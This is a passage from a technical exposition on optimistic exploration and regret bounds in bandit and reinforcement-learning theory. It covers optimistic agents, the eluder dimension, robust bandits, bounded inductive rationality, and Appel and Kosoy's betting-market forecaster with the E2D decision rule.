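4. If Sceptic refutes the hypothesis, the agent discards it and returns to step 1.

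Suppose one of the hypotheses that the agent hasn't refuted is true. The hypothesis that the agent picks then predicts at least as much reward as the true one. If the agent gets the predicted reward, it has no regret relative to the true hypothesis, even if the one it picked is false in other respects. If it gets less, the shortfall is evidence against the hypothesis it picked.

For the second lever, this shortfall can be calculated from the earlier coin bet. If the lever succeeds half the time, refutation at the 5 per cent level takes about 13.4 pulls. The familiar lever would have given 0.2 more successes per pull, so the agent loses about 2.7 successes by running the test. If the true rate is 0.75, refutation takes far longer, but the agent has no reason to mind the delay, because the lever is still better than the familiar one even though the hypothesis is false.

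*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the same explanation for why algorithms such as UCB1 use optimistic estimates. If the estimate for the chosen arm is accurate, the agent is in the best case it could have hoped for. If the estimate is too high, the agent substantially narrows its uncertainty about that arm, which can happen only a limited number of times.

### False promises and false warnings

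An agent that follows the optimistic rule will act on a false hypothesis that predicts more reward than the agent can get, and so discover the error. But it may never test a false warning, meaning a hypothesis that puts an action's reward too low.

The greedy learner described earlier settled on an arm worth 0.5 because it believed that the other arm, really worth 0.9, was worth only 0.1. An optimist with the same two candidate reward functions tries the other arm, because the candidate that values it at 0.9 has not been refuted. The trial refutes the candidate that values it at 0.1. If the other arm is instead worth 0.4, and the candidates value it at 0.1 and 0.4, the optimist never pulls it, because neither value exceeds 0.5. The false hypothesis that the arm is worth 0.1 is then never refuted, but this does no harm, because the arm is still worth less than the one the agent already pulls.

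Optimism protects an agent from false warnings only as far as the true hypotheses in its class are informative. Suppose the familiar arm is worth 0.5 and an untried arm is worth 0.9, but the only hypotheses about the untried arm are "it gives 0.1" and "it may give anything". The second is true but guarantees nothing from that arm, so the agent stays with the familiar arm and forgoes 0.4 per round. Its regret relative to every true hypothesis in the class is still zero, because none of them guarantees more than 0.5.

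An optimist also takes risks that an agent maximizing expected reward would decline. The earlier agent, which believed there was a 5 per cent chance that a better arm existed, valued a trial at 4.82 and staying put at 5. An optimist would make the trial, even though by that agent's beliefs it lowers expected reward by 0.18. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, defend this behaviour with axioms of rational choice weaker than the usual ones. They argue that the weaker axioms suit an agent that faces a long series of choices in an unknown environment and cannot plan its whole life in advance.

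They illustrate the difference with options whose returns lie in known intervals. One option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, and another between 0.2 and 0.85. With uniform beliefs over each interval, the expected returns are 0.75 and 0.525, so an agent maximizing expected return chooses the first option. An optimist chooses the second, because it might return 0.85. Neither agent would choose an option that returns between 0 and 0.3, since its best case is worse than the first option's worst case. But some algorithms have phases of pure exploration in which they pick whatever is most uncertain. Between the intervals from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.8, such an algorithm would pick the lower one because it is wider. Sunehag and Hutter criticize one such algorithm, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), for trying to eliminate every wrong environment, whether or not doing so is useful.

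Optimism is not always the most efficient way to learn, since an optimistic agent would never read the gauge in the earlier example. The rule also assumes that the agent can recover from a disappointing trial, which is not true when the harm is permanent.

### One contradiction at a time

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves that the rule works for any finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. In a deterministic environment, the history and the action fix the next observation and reward, so a single wrong prediction disproves a hypothesis without any betting. The agent picks the environment that offers the highest discounted reward and follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it, then picks again from the environments that fit the whole record.

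Each contradiction rules out at least one false environment and never the true one, so the contradictions eventually stop. After that, the agent's chosen environment predicts every reward correctly, so the agent gets the maximum reward possible in that environment, which is at least the maximum possible in the true one. The agent therefore acts optimally from then on, although it may never find out which environment it is in.

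This argument requires the chosen environment to remain the most attractive survivor until something contradicts it. It does, because if another survivor offered more reward from some later date, the agent could have planned to follow its present policy until then and switch to the other environment's best policy. Both environments give the same rewards up to the switch, so this plan would have offered more from the start, and the agent would have picked the other environment.

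Let $m$ be the number of environments, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of rounds in which the agent's policy is worth more than $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy is at most

$$(m-1)\,\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fraction is the length of a window chosen so that all later rewards total at most $\varepsilon$ in value. If the chosen environment predicts correctly throughout the window, the agent gets nearly all the reward that environment offered. An error larger than $\varepsilon$ is therefore possible only in the window before a contradiction, and there are at most $m-1$ contradictions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten environments, the window is about 46 rounds long, and the agent makes larger errors in at most 414 rounds. The bound compares policies from the situation the agent has reached,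 so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

In a random environment, a false hypothesis may give positive probability to everything that happens, so Sunehag and Hutter's agent drops an environment once its probability for the record falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any environment on the list gives it. This is another form of the betting test. The agent drops the true environment only if some rival's likelihood ratio against it reaches $1/z$, which by Ville's inequality has probability at most $z$ for each rival. With eleven environments and $z = 0.005$, the agent keeps the true one forever with probability at least 95 per cent. If it does, the predictions that the never-dropped environments make for the policy the agent follows converge to the truth, so that policy eventually comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The theorem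 does not bound how long this takes.

### Laws that predict only some features

The number of possible environments is often very large. Suppose there are 20 doors, and each door either always gives a coin or never does. There are then $2^{20}$ possible environments, so the bound above allows over a million contradictions. But an agent that opens a door and finds nothing rules out half of the environments at once, since that door gives a coin in half of them.

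Sunehag and Hutter's later paper formalizes this with laws. A law predicts some features of the next observation and makes no prediction about the others. It is similar to a partial hypothesis but deterministic, and several laws can be true together. In the example, "door 7 gives a coin" is a law that predicts the reward if the agent opens door 7 and makes no prediction otherwise. Forty such laws, two for each door, generate all the environments. An environment is a set of laws that never contradict one another and together predict every feature after every history and action.

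When an observation contradicts a law, the agent drops every environment that contains that law. The number of contradictions is therefore at most the number of laws minus the smallest number needed to make up an environment, here $40 - 20 = 20$. The optimist starts with the environment in which every door gives a coin. It opens one door after another until it finds a coin, then keeps opening that door forever. It may never learn what is behind the other doors, but it doesn't need to, because no door gives more than one coin.

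The improvement depends on structure in the class. Any environment can be treated as a single law that predicts everything, and if the whole class is treated this way, the bound stays linear in the number of environments. Sunehag and Hutter note that this is the best possible rate for classes in general.

### Counting the surprises that remain

The number of possible environments is infinite if, for example, success rates can take any value. The eluder dimension instead counts how many more times a result could surprise the agent, given the hypotheses it has not yet refuted. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* for bandits in which the arms' rewards depend on one another. A hypothesis here is a function $f$ that gives the mean reward $f(a)$ of each action $a$.

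Ignoring noise, an action can surprise the agent if two functions agree on all the actions so far but disagree about this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action can do so. The full definition allows for a tolerance $\varepsilon$. An action $a$ is independent of the earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ at scale $\varepsilon$ if some pair of functions satisfies

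$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(a_i)-g(a_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |f(a)-g(a)|>\varepsilon.$$

The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which each action is independent of its predecessors at one common scale of at least $\varepsilon$.

An optimistic agent acts on the surviving function that predicts the highest reward. If the reward is lower than predicted, that function agreed with the true one about the earlier actions but disagrees about this one. The action was therefore independent of the earlier ones, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen. When rewards are noisy, the agent may need many trials to detect each such error. Russo and Van Roy use the eluder dimension to derive a regret bound that covers both upper-confidence algorithms and Thompson sampling.

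Suppose each of a thousand arms has three known features, and its mean reward is a linear function of them. Without noise, the rewards of three arms with linearly independent features determine the whole function, so the agent can be surprised at most three times. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the dimension for linear functions of $d$ features is of order $d\ln(B/\varepsilon)$ regardless of the number of arms, according to *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022). Here $B$ reflects the size of the problem.

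Other simple-looking classes are much harder. Suppose at most one of $n$ boxes contains a prize. The agent may open $n-1$ empty boxes and still not know what is in the last one, so the eluder dimension is $n$. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of how much data a passive learner needs, is only 1 for this class. A passive learner can predict "empty" for every box and rarely be wrong, but an agent that wants the prize has to find it. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) separates the two measures using an example with the same values, and explains that an agent needs a guarantee that exploring will inform it, whereas the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension reflects only that exploring could do so.

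### Hypotheses that recommend and promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, base a theory of choice on testing promises. In each round the agent faces a finite set of options. A hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promise, which is a number between 0 and 1, and doesn't need to describe an environment. The agent chooses an option, announces an estimate of its reward, and then receives the reward. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined, so it involves no claims about what they would have given.

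The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the actual reward minus the promised reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record must fall without limit, as measured in those rounds. The agent therefore has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, but it need not test one that does so only finitely often.

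One example offers a choice in round $t$ between a known amount $x_t$ and the $2^t$-th binary digit of $\pi$, which is 0 or 1. Calculating these digits soon becomes infeasible, and an agent that cannot predict them better than chance should take the digit only when $x_t$ is below 0.5. Two kinds of hypothesis are enough for it to learn this. One always recommends the known amount and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record is always 0, so from some round on, the agent's estimate has to be at least $x_t$. The other always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. Its record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent's estimate has to stay at or above 0.49 too. The same argument with promises ever closer to 0.5 shows that the estimate must approach at least the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$. Since the agent may not overestimate, it also has to earn that much on average, which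 it can do only by choosing correctly in almost every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis number $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has failed many times eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round goes to zero, and the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than the allowances paid out so far. In the example, that is about 24 over a million rounds.

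Suppose hypothesis number 1 always promises 0.8, but its option always yields a reward of 0, while a reliable rival bids 0.5. After the first few rounds, hypothesis number 1 has to save at least 0.5 for each test, and it loses that money every time. The round number therefore grows by about 65 per cent from one test to the next. The agent makes fewer than 30 tests in the first million rounds, much as if it explored that option with probability $2/t$ in round $t$.

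The agent must have somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the factor by which the agent's computing time exceeds that of the hypotheses can grow as slowly as one likes. Their guarantees hold only in the limit and cover only the current round's reward, so the agent does not learn to give up reward now for more later.

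### Learning what an adversary can do

The rules so far mostly don't address computing time when there are infinitely many partial hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an optimistic learner that runs in polynomial time for one infinite class of them. A robust bandit is a bandit with partial hypotheses and an adversary, in which the learner calculates its reward from the outcome it sees.

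In their linear version, arms $x$ and outcomes $y$ are vectors in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations for the mean outcome,

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0,$$

and the adversary may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies them. For example, the equations might fix the total sales of two shops for each advertising plan but leave the split between the shops open. A technical condition keeps the solutions from merely grazing the outcome ball.

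The learner joins each arm and mean outcome into one vector $w = (1, x, y)$. The vectors that satisfy the true equations form a linear subspace $L$, which the learner doesn't know. It represents what it has seen so far by an ellipsoid centred on the origin,

$$E_V = \{w : w^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} w \le 1\},$$

which starts as a small ball of radius $1/\sqrt{n}$. The learner then works in blocks of $n$ rounds.

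1. For each arm, it finds the mean outcomes whose vectors lie in the ellipsoid. These are its current guess of what the adversary can do.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, it picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the guessed outcomes.
3. It plays this arm for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
4. If the vector $w$ for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid by replacing $V$ with $V + ww^{\mathsf T}$. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

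The rule is optimistic because the learner assumes that the adversary can do little beyond what it has already done, and a smaller set of possible outcomes has a better worst case.

Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound rests on three facts. First, the average of $n$ outcomes has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so every vector in the ellipsoid is within about that distance of $L$. Second, outcomes that close to $L$ can give at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ less than the arm's guaranteed value. Third, each enlargement more than doubles the determinant of $V$, whose growth is limited, so the number of enlargements is of order $\ln n$.

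In a block without an enlargement, the average outcome was among the learner's guesses. The average reward is therefore at least the worst case that the learner expected, which is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ below the guaranteed value of the best arm. Such a block costs at most about $\sqrt{n}$, and there are at most $T/n$ of them in $T$ rounds. A block with an enlargement can cost an amount of order $n$. Leaving out constants, the total regret is at most about

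$$n\ln n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and a block length of $T^{2/3}$ makes this of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds. The constants are large, though. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, the explicit bound allows 153 enlargements at this block length, more than the number of blocks, so it is informative only for longer runs.

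The learner may never discover all of $L$. If the adversary uses only some of the outcomes that the equations allow, the learner cannot tell from the record whether others are possible. This does not matter for regret. Suppose one arm guarantees 0.5 and another only 0.3, but the adversary always lets the second arm give 0.6. The learner plays the second arm and wrongly treats 0.6 as guaranteed, yet it gets more than the 0.5 that an agent that knew $L$ could guarantee. If the adversary later cuts the reward to 0.3, the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid and the learner corrects its guess. The adversary can delay such corrections for as long as it likes, but the linear structure limits how many it can force.

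### From $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$

Fixed blocks waste time, because the learner keeps playing a disappointing arm until the block ends. Kosoy and Pathak's improved learner checks the average after every round. It also replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty. Writing $p(x,y)$ for $w^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}w$, which is larger the further an outcome lies from what the learner has seen, it scores each arm by

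$$\min_{y}\,\big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\,\big]$$

and plays the arm with the highest score. The minimum now runs over every outcome in the ball, but unfamiliar outcomes count for less because of the penalty. The block ends as soon as its length times the penalty term $p$ of the average outcome reaches 1. A glaring surprise can end it after one round, while a slight discrepancy has to persist.

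Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a block of length $n$ adds at most $\lambda + n/\lambda$ to the regret. The determinant argument limits the number of blocks to order $\ln T$, so total regret is at most about $\lambda\ln T + T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. No learner can guarantee slower growth, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is a known lower bound. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from $T^{2/3}$ when they gave it their notes.

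Both learners have to find the arm with the best worst case, which is a minimization inside a maximization. Convex duality turns the inner minimization into a maximization, leaving a single maximization with a quadratic objective and at most nine quadratic constraints, whatever the dimensions. Daniel Bienstock had published an algorithm that solves such problems to any desired precision in polynomial time.

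### Where the computation becomes intractable

Small changes to the class make efficient learning impossible under standard assumptions. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its regret is at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the problem's size, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A simplex generalizes a triangle to any number of dimensions, and a polytope is any bounded shape with flat faces.

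| Set of arms | Set of outcomes | Coefficients of the outcome in the equations | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Same for every arm | Possible |
| Simplex | Ball | Same for every arm | Possible |
| Ball | Simplex | Same for every arm | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | Same for every arm | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Linear in the arm | NP-hard |

If the arms form a simplex, the learner needs to consider only its corners, and a simplex in $n$ dimensions has just $n+1$ of them. A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, and choosing the best one can encode MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

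In all three hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. An efficient learner would also solve this planning problem. One could run the learner against a simulated adversary that always picks nearly the worst outcome, stop at a random round, and take the arm the learner was playing, which would probably be close to the best.

However, learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak's last construction amounts to choosing a committee of $k$ people from $n$ candidates. Each hypothesis specifies one committee in which every pair gets along and places no constraints on other pairs. Planning is trivial because the agent should choose that committee. After each choice, the agent sees a chart of which pairs get along, and its reward is the share of pairs on its committee that do.

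Suppose the adversary shows the same chart in every round. A false hypothesis is easy to refute, because one pair on its committee that doesn't get along is enough. The surviving hypotheses are exactly those whose committees have no such pair, and each predicts the maximum reward of 1. An optimist can pick any survivor, but with 100 candidates and committees of 20 there are about $5\times10^{20}$ hypotheses to search. Finding a survivor is the clique problem, another standard NP-hard problem. Every other efficient learner faces the same obstacle, because it loses reward in each round until it finds a committee without such a pair.

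## How can betting and learning be combined in one agent?

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy design an agent that uses all its hypotheses at once, whereas an optimistic agent follows one unrefuted hypothesis at a time. Bettors trade on behalf of the hypotheses, and their trades produce a forecast of what each action would lead to. The agent then chooses an action by weighing each action's forecast reward against the evidence it would supply.

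The design is for tasks made of separate rounds. In each round, the action and the observation determine the reward. A partial hypothesis assigns each action a credal set that stays the same in every round.

### Regret against the guaranteed value

If $V_M$ is the guaranteed value per round of a partial hypothesis $M$, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T\,V_M - E[\text{total reward}],$$

with the adversary at its worst. Kosoy studied this kind of regret in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. One of her examples is a system that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and both roads cross a third road. The total number of trips is stable on average, but nobody can predict how the residents will split up. The split may depend on the weather, the films or the light settings themselves.

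Suppose 3,000 residents drive each day, 3,000 other drivers use the third road, and the lights at each crossing have a two-minute cycle. A driver who meets a red light waits for half the red phase on average. If the lights are red for the residents two thirds of the time at both crossings, the expected total wait for all drivers is 2,000 minutes a day, however the residents divide between the crossings. No other setting guarantees a lower total, so the system's regret is the amount by which its expected total wait exceeds 2,000 minutes a day.

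The usual theory of adversarial bandits compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. If all the residents always went to the beach, the system could have kept the cinema road red almost permanently and divided the time equally at the other crossing, for a total of about 1,500 minutes. This comparison assumes that the residents would still have gone to the beach under those settings. Kosoy points out that her adversary chooses only actual outcomes, so what would have happened under a different action is undefined. Appel and Kosoy add that regret in hindsight can be hopelessly large. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that for some tasks with several steps, this regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

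The guaranteed value is a weaker benchmark, but the agent must have low regret against every true hypothesis. If the true hypotheses guarantee 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 per round, the agent earns about 0.7 or more. It therefore benefits when the environment is less hostile than its vaguest true hypothesis allows.

### The bettors and their forecast

Appel and Kosoy call their forecaster RUE, for Robust Universal Estimator. It works as a market in which the bettors' total wealth is always 1. Each of the $|H|$ hypotheses has a bettor that starts with $1/(2|H|)$, so together these bettors start with half the wealth. A pessimistic bettor, which bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, starts with almost all of the other half. A uniform bettor, which bets that all observations are equally likely, starts with the rest.

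The market measures disagreement by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions,

$$D^2(\mu,\nu) = 1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)}.$$

This is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if no observation is possible under both. For a given action $a$, let $\hat\mu$ be the forecast, let $\nu$ be the nearest distribution to it in the hypothesis's credal set, and let $d_M(a)$ be the squared distance between the two. After the agent takes the action and observes $o$, the wealth of the hypothesis's bettor changes by the factor

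$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\hat\mu(o)}}+d_M(a).$$

Taking the square root makes the likelihood-ratio bet less extreme. The root is above 1 if the observation was more likely under the hypothesis than under the forecast, and below 1 if less likely. Under the forecast, the root's expected value is $1-d_M(a)$, so adding $d_M(a)$ makes the bet fair at the market's odds.

If the forecast lies inside the credal set, the nearest distribution is the forecast itself. The ratio is then 1 and the distance is 0, so the bettor's wealth does not change. This always happens when the hypothesis places no constraint on the chosen action, because its credal set then contains every distribution. This has the same effect as a refund in a decision market.

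The pessimistic bettor's factor is $1+\lambda(\hat r-r)$, where $\hat r$ is the expected reward under the forecast, $r$ is the actual reward and $\lambda$ is a small stake. This bettor gains whenever $r$ is less than $\hat r$. The uniform bettor ensures that the forecast gives every observation a positive probability, which prevents division by zero in the square root.

For each action, the market chooses the forecast $\mu$ that minimizes

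$$\sum_B 2\,w_B\,D^2(\mu, B)+w_P\,\lambda\,E_\mu[r].$$

Here $w_B$ is the wealth of bettor $B$, $D^2(\mu,B)$ is the squared distance from $\mu$ to the nearest distribution in $B$'s credal set, and $w_P$ is the pessimistic bettor's wealth. The forecast is therefore a compromise in which richer bettors have more influence. The sum is a convex function of $\mu$, so standard methods can find the minimum if there are finitely many observations and hypotheses. By contrast, proving that suitable prices exist in Kosoy's market for passive forecasting required a fixed-point theorem.

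This choice of forecast also conserves total wealth. At the minimum, shifting a little probability towards any observation $o$ leaves the sum unchanged to first order. The rate of change in that direction equals, up to sign, the bettors' total profit if $o$ occurs, so their total profit is zero whatever the agent observes.

### One round with two levers

Suppose the agent will play 1,000 rounds with two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Hypothesis A is that the first lever succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, and it places no constraint on the second. Hypothesis B is that the first lever succeeds at most 50 per cent of the time and the second at least 70 per cent. The bettors for A and B start with 0.25 each and the pessimistic bettor with 0.5. (The uniform bettor's share is small enough to ignore.)

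The forecast success rate for the first lever is 0.646, which lies between the two claims. For the second lever it is 0.677, slightly below 0.7 because only the pessimistic bettor opposes B there. The table shows the bettors' wealth after the first round.

| Lever pulled | Reward | Bettor for A | Bettor for B | Pessimistic bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2820 | 0.2227 | 0.4953 |
| First | 0 | 0.1917 | 0.2998 | 0.5085 |
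| Second | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2542 | 0.4958 |
| Second | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2411 | 0.5089 |

Every row adds up to 1. If the first lever gives 0, the factor for A is $\sqrt{0.2/0.354}+0.015\approx 0.767$, the factor for B is $\sqrt{0.5/0.354}+0.011\approx 1.199$, and the pessimistic bettor's factor is $1+0.0263\times 0.646\approx 1.017$. If the agent pulls the second lever, A's bettor keeps exactly 0.25, and money moves only between the other two bettors.

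### How far the forecast can stray

No bettor can ever own more than the total wealth of 1, so a hypothesis's bettor can multiply its starting wealth by at most $2|H|$. If the hypothesis is true, the logarithm of its bettor's wealth rises on average by at least $d_M(a)$ whenever the agent takes action $a$. The forecasts therefore cannot stray from a true hypothesis indefinitely. After an allowance for luck, Appel and Kosoy prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

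$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} E\big[d_{M,t}(a_t)\big]\le\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

The expectation is over the agent's random choice of action in round $t$. The sum is the forecasts' total inaccuracy relative to the true hypothesis $M$. The bound holds for every policy and every adversary that obeys $M$. When $\delta$ is 1 per cent, the bound is about 6.0 for two hypotheses and 12.2 for a thousand, however many rounds the agent plays. The forecast for an action that the agent never takes can stay wrong forever, because that action adds nothing to the sum.

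Accuracy in this sense is not enough for good decisions. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the hypothesis that an arm gives at least 0.7 is true. The arm reliably gives 0.8, but the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so its inaccuracy is zero in every round. Now suppose a second arm reliably gives 0.85 and the forecast for it is correct. An agent that trusts the forecasts will keep choosing the first arm and lose 0.05 per round.

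The pessimistic bettor prevents this. Each time the forecast is 0.9 and the reward is 0.8, the bettor's wealth grows by the factor $1+0.1\lambda$. In a task of 1,000 rounds, $\lambda$ is about 0.026, so the bettor would go from half of the total wealth to all of it in about 264 rounds, and the forecast has to come down before then.

The size of the stake is a compromise. With a very small stake, the bettor takes a long time to grow rich, and with a large one, it loses too much to random variation in the rewards. Luck aside, the total overestimate is at most $\ln 2/\lambda+\lambda T$, which is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the forecasts exceed the expected rewards by a total of at most

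$$\sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right).$$

With $\delta$ at 1 per cent, this is about $4.7\sqrt{T}$, or an average of 0.0047 per round over a million rounds.

*New paper: infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, an online announcement of the work, explains that the pessimistic bettor keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic relative to the actual environment. They are not worst-case forecasts, which would be based on the assumption that everything unobserved is hostile. Infra-Bayesianism is the wider theory of agents that reason with partial hypotheses. The announcement also links RUE to Garrabrant induction, a theory of uncertainty about logical statements in which a market likewise prevents any trader from making unlimited profits.

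### Dropping hypotheses

The agent uses a decision rule called E2D (Estimations to Decisions). For each hypothesis, the agent keeps a running total of the distance between the hypothesis and the forecasts, with each round's distance averaged over the actions the agent might have taken. It drops a hypothesis once the total exceeds the budget $\beta=\ln(2|H|/\delta)$. By the bound on inaccuracy, it drops any given true hypothesis with probability at most $\delta$.

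Dropping a hypothesis is a refutation at level $\delta$ in the betting sense. Let $g(o)$ be the factor that the hypothesis's own bettor receives, and let $\bar d$ be the hypothesis's average distance from the forecast in that round. Sceptic can bet against the hypothesis with the payoff

$$S(o)=\frac{1}{g(o)\,(1-\bar d)}.$$

Appel and Kosoy's proof shows that this payoff has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Sceptic's capital is then the bettor's starting wealth divided by its current wealth, times a product of factors $1/(1-\bar d)$. The starting wealth is $1/(2|H|)$, the current wealth is at most 1, and each factor is at least $e^{\bar d}$, so Sceptic's capital is at least $e^{\sum\bar d}/(2|H|)$, a bound that reaches $1/\delta$ when the total distance reaches $\beta$. This bet is fair only on average over the agent's random choice of action, as are the reweighted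 bets on another policy's data.

E2D can therefore reject false hypotheses, unlike the market for passive forecasting. It can still fail to reject a false hypothesis if the forecasts for the actions the agent takes stay close to that hypothesis's credal sets.

### Weighing reward against evidence

To choose an action, the agent compares its forecast with the hypotheses it has not dropped. A hypothesis that predicts more reward than the agent now expects is of little concern if the agent's actions will soon provide evidence against it. The danger comes from hypotheses that predict high reward but are hard to distinguish from the forecast through the agent's actions, because one of them could be true without the agent noticing.

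The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures the most that the agent can lose in this way. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and let $\hat r(a)$ be that action's expected reward under the forecast. Each hypothesis gets a weight $m(M)\ge 0$, and the weights add up to at most 1. The coefficient is

$$\min_p\,\max_m\ \sum_M m(M)\Big(V_M-\sum_a p(a)\,\hat r(a)\Big)$$

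subject to

$$\sum_M m(M)\sum_a p(a)\,d_M(a)\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The first expression is the gap between the reward the hypotheses predict and the reward the agent expects. The constraint limits how far the hypotheses may be from the forecast on the actions the agent is likely to take. E2D sets $\varepsilon^2=\beta/T$, which spreads the budget evenly over the rounds. It then finds the minimizing probabilities $p$ and draws its next action from them.

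Suppose the forecast is that the first lever succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. One remaining hypothesis agrees with this exactly. Another is that the second lever succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent pulls the second lever. The squared distance between success rates of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.0513, so the second hypothesis can have a weight of at most $\varepsilon^2/(0.0513\,q)$. The possible loss per round, as long as this weight is below 1, is

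$$0.1\,q+0.2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{0.0513\,q}.$$

The first term is the forecast loss from pulling the second lever. The second is the potential loss from neglecting that lever if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With two hypotheses, $\delta$ at 1 per cent and about 60,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The loss is then smallest at $q\approx 0.062$, where it is 0.0125 per round. The possible loss would be 0.2 if the agent never pulled the second lever and about 0.1 if it always did.

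If the forecast stays the same, the agent exceeds the budget for the false hypothesis after about 1,870 rounds, in which it pulls the second lever about 117 times. It then drops the hypothesis and stops pulling that lever, having lost about 12 successes. A bettor who knew the right bet from the start would have needed only about 21 pulls to reject the hypothesis at the same level. The extra pulls are one disadvantage of a method that works for any finite list of partial hypotheses.

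Appel and Kosoy also show that the coefficient can be calculated by valuing evidence in units of reward. In the lever example, the best value is about 62 successes per unit of squared distance. The agent will then take actions that could never be optimal, such as reading the gauge described earlier, which gives no reward. Suppose the false hypothesis's prediction of the gauge reading is a squared distance of 0.5 from the forecast. Reading the gauge forgoes 0.6 successes, or 1.2 per unit of squared distance, while pulling the second lever forgoes about 1.9 per unit. The agent therefore reads the gauge in about 0.8 per cent of rounds and does not pull the second lever.

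*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the coefficient and the name E2D, and studied hypotheses that fix a single distribution for each action. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) introduced a version with a sharp cutoff, which ignores every hypothesis more than a set distance from the forecast. Appel and Kosoy could not adapt the algorithm for that version to partial hypotheses, because they could not prove anything about the agent's regret relative to hypotheses beyond the cutoff. In the fuzzy version, a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half the weight.

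### The regret theorem

Let $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ be the value of the coefficient for the worst possible forecast, and let $\alpha$ now stand for the bound on total over-optimism. If $M$ is true, the regret of E2D over $T$ rounds is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

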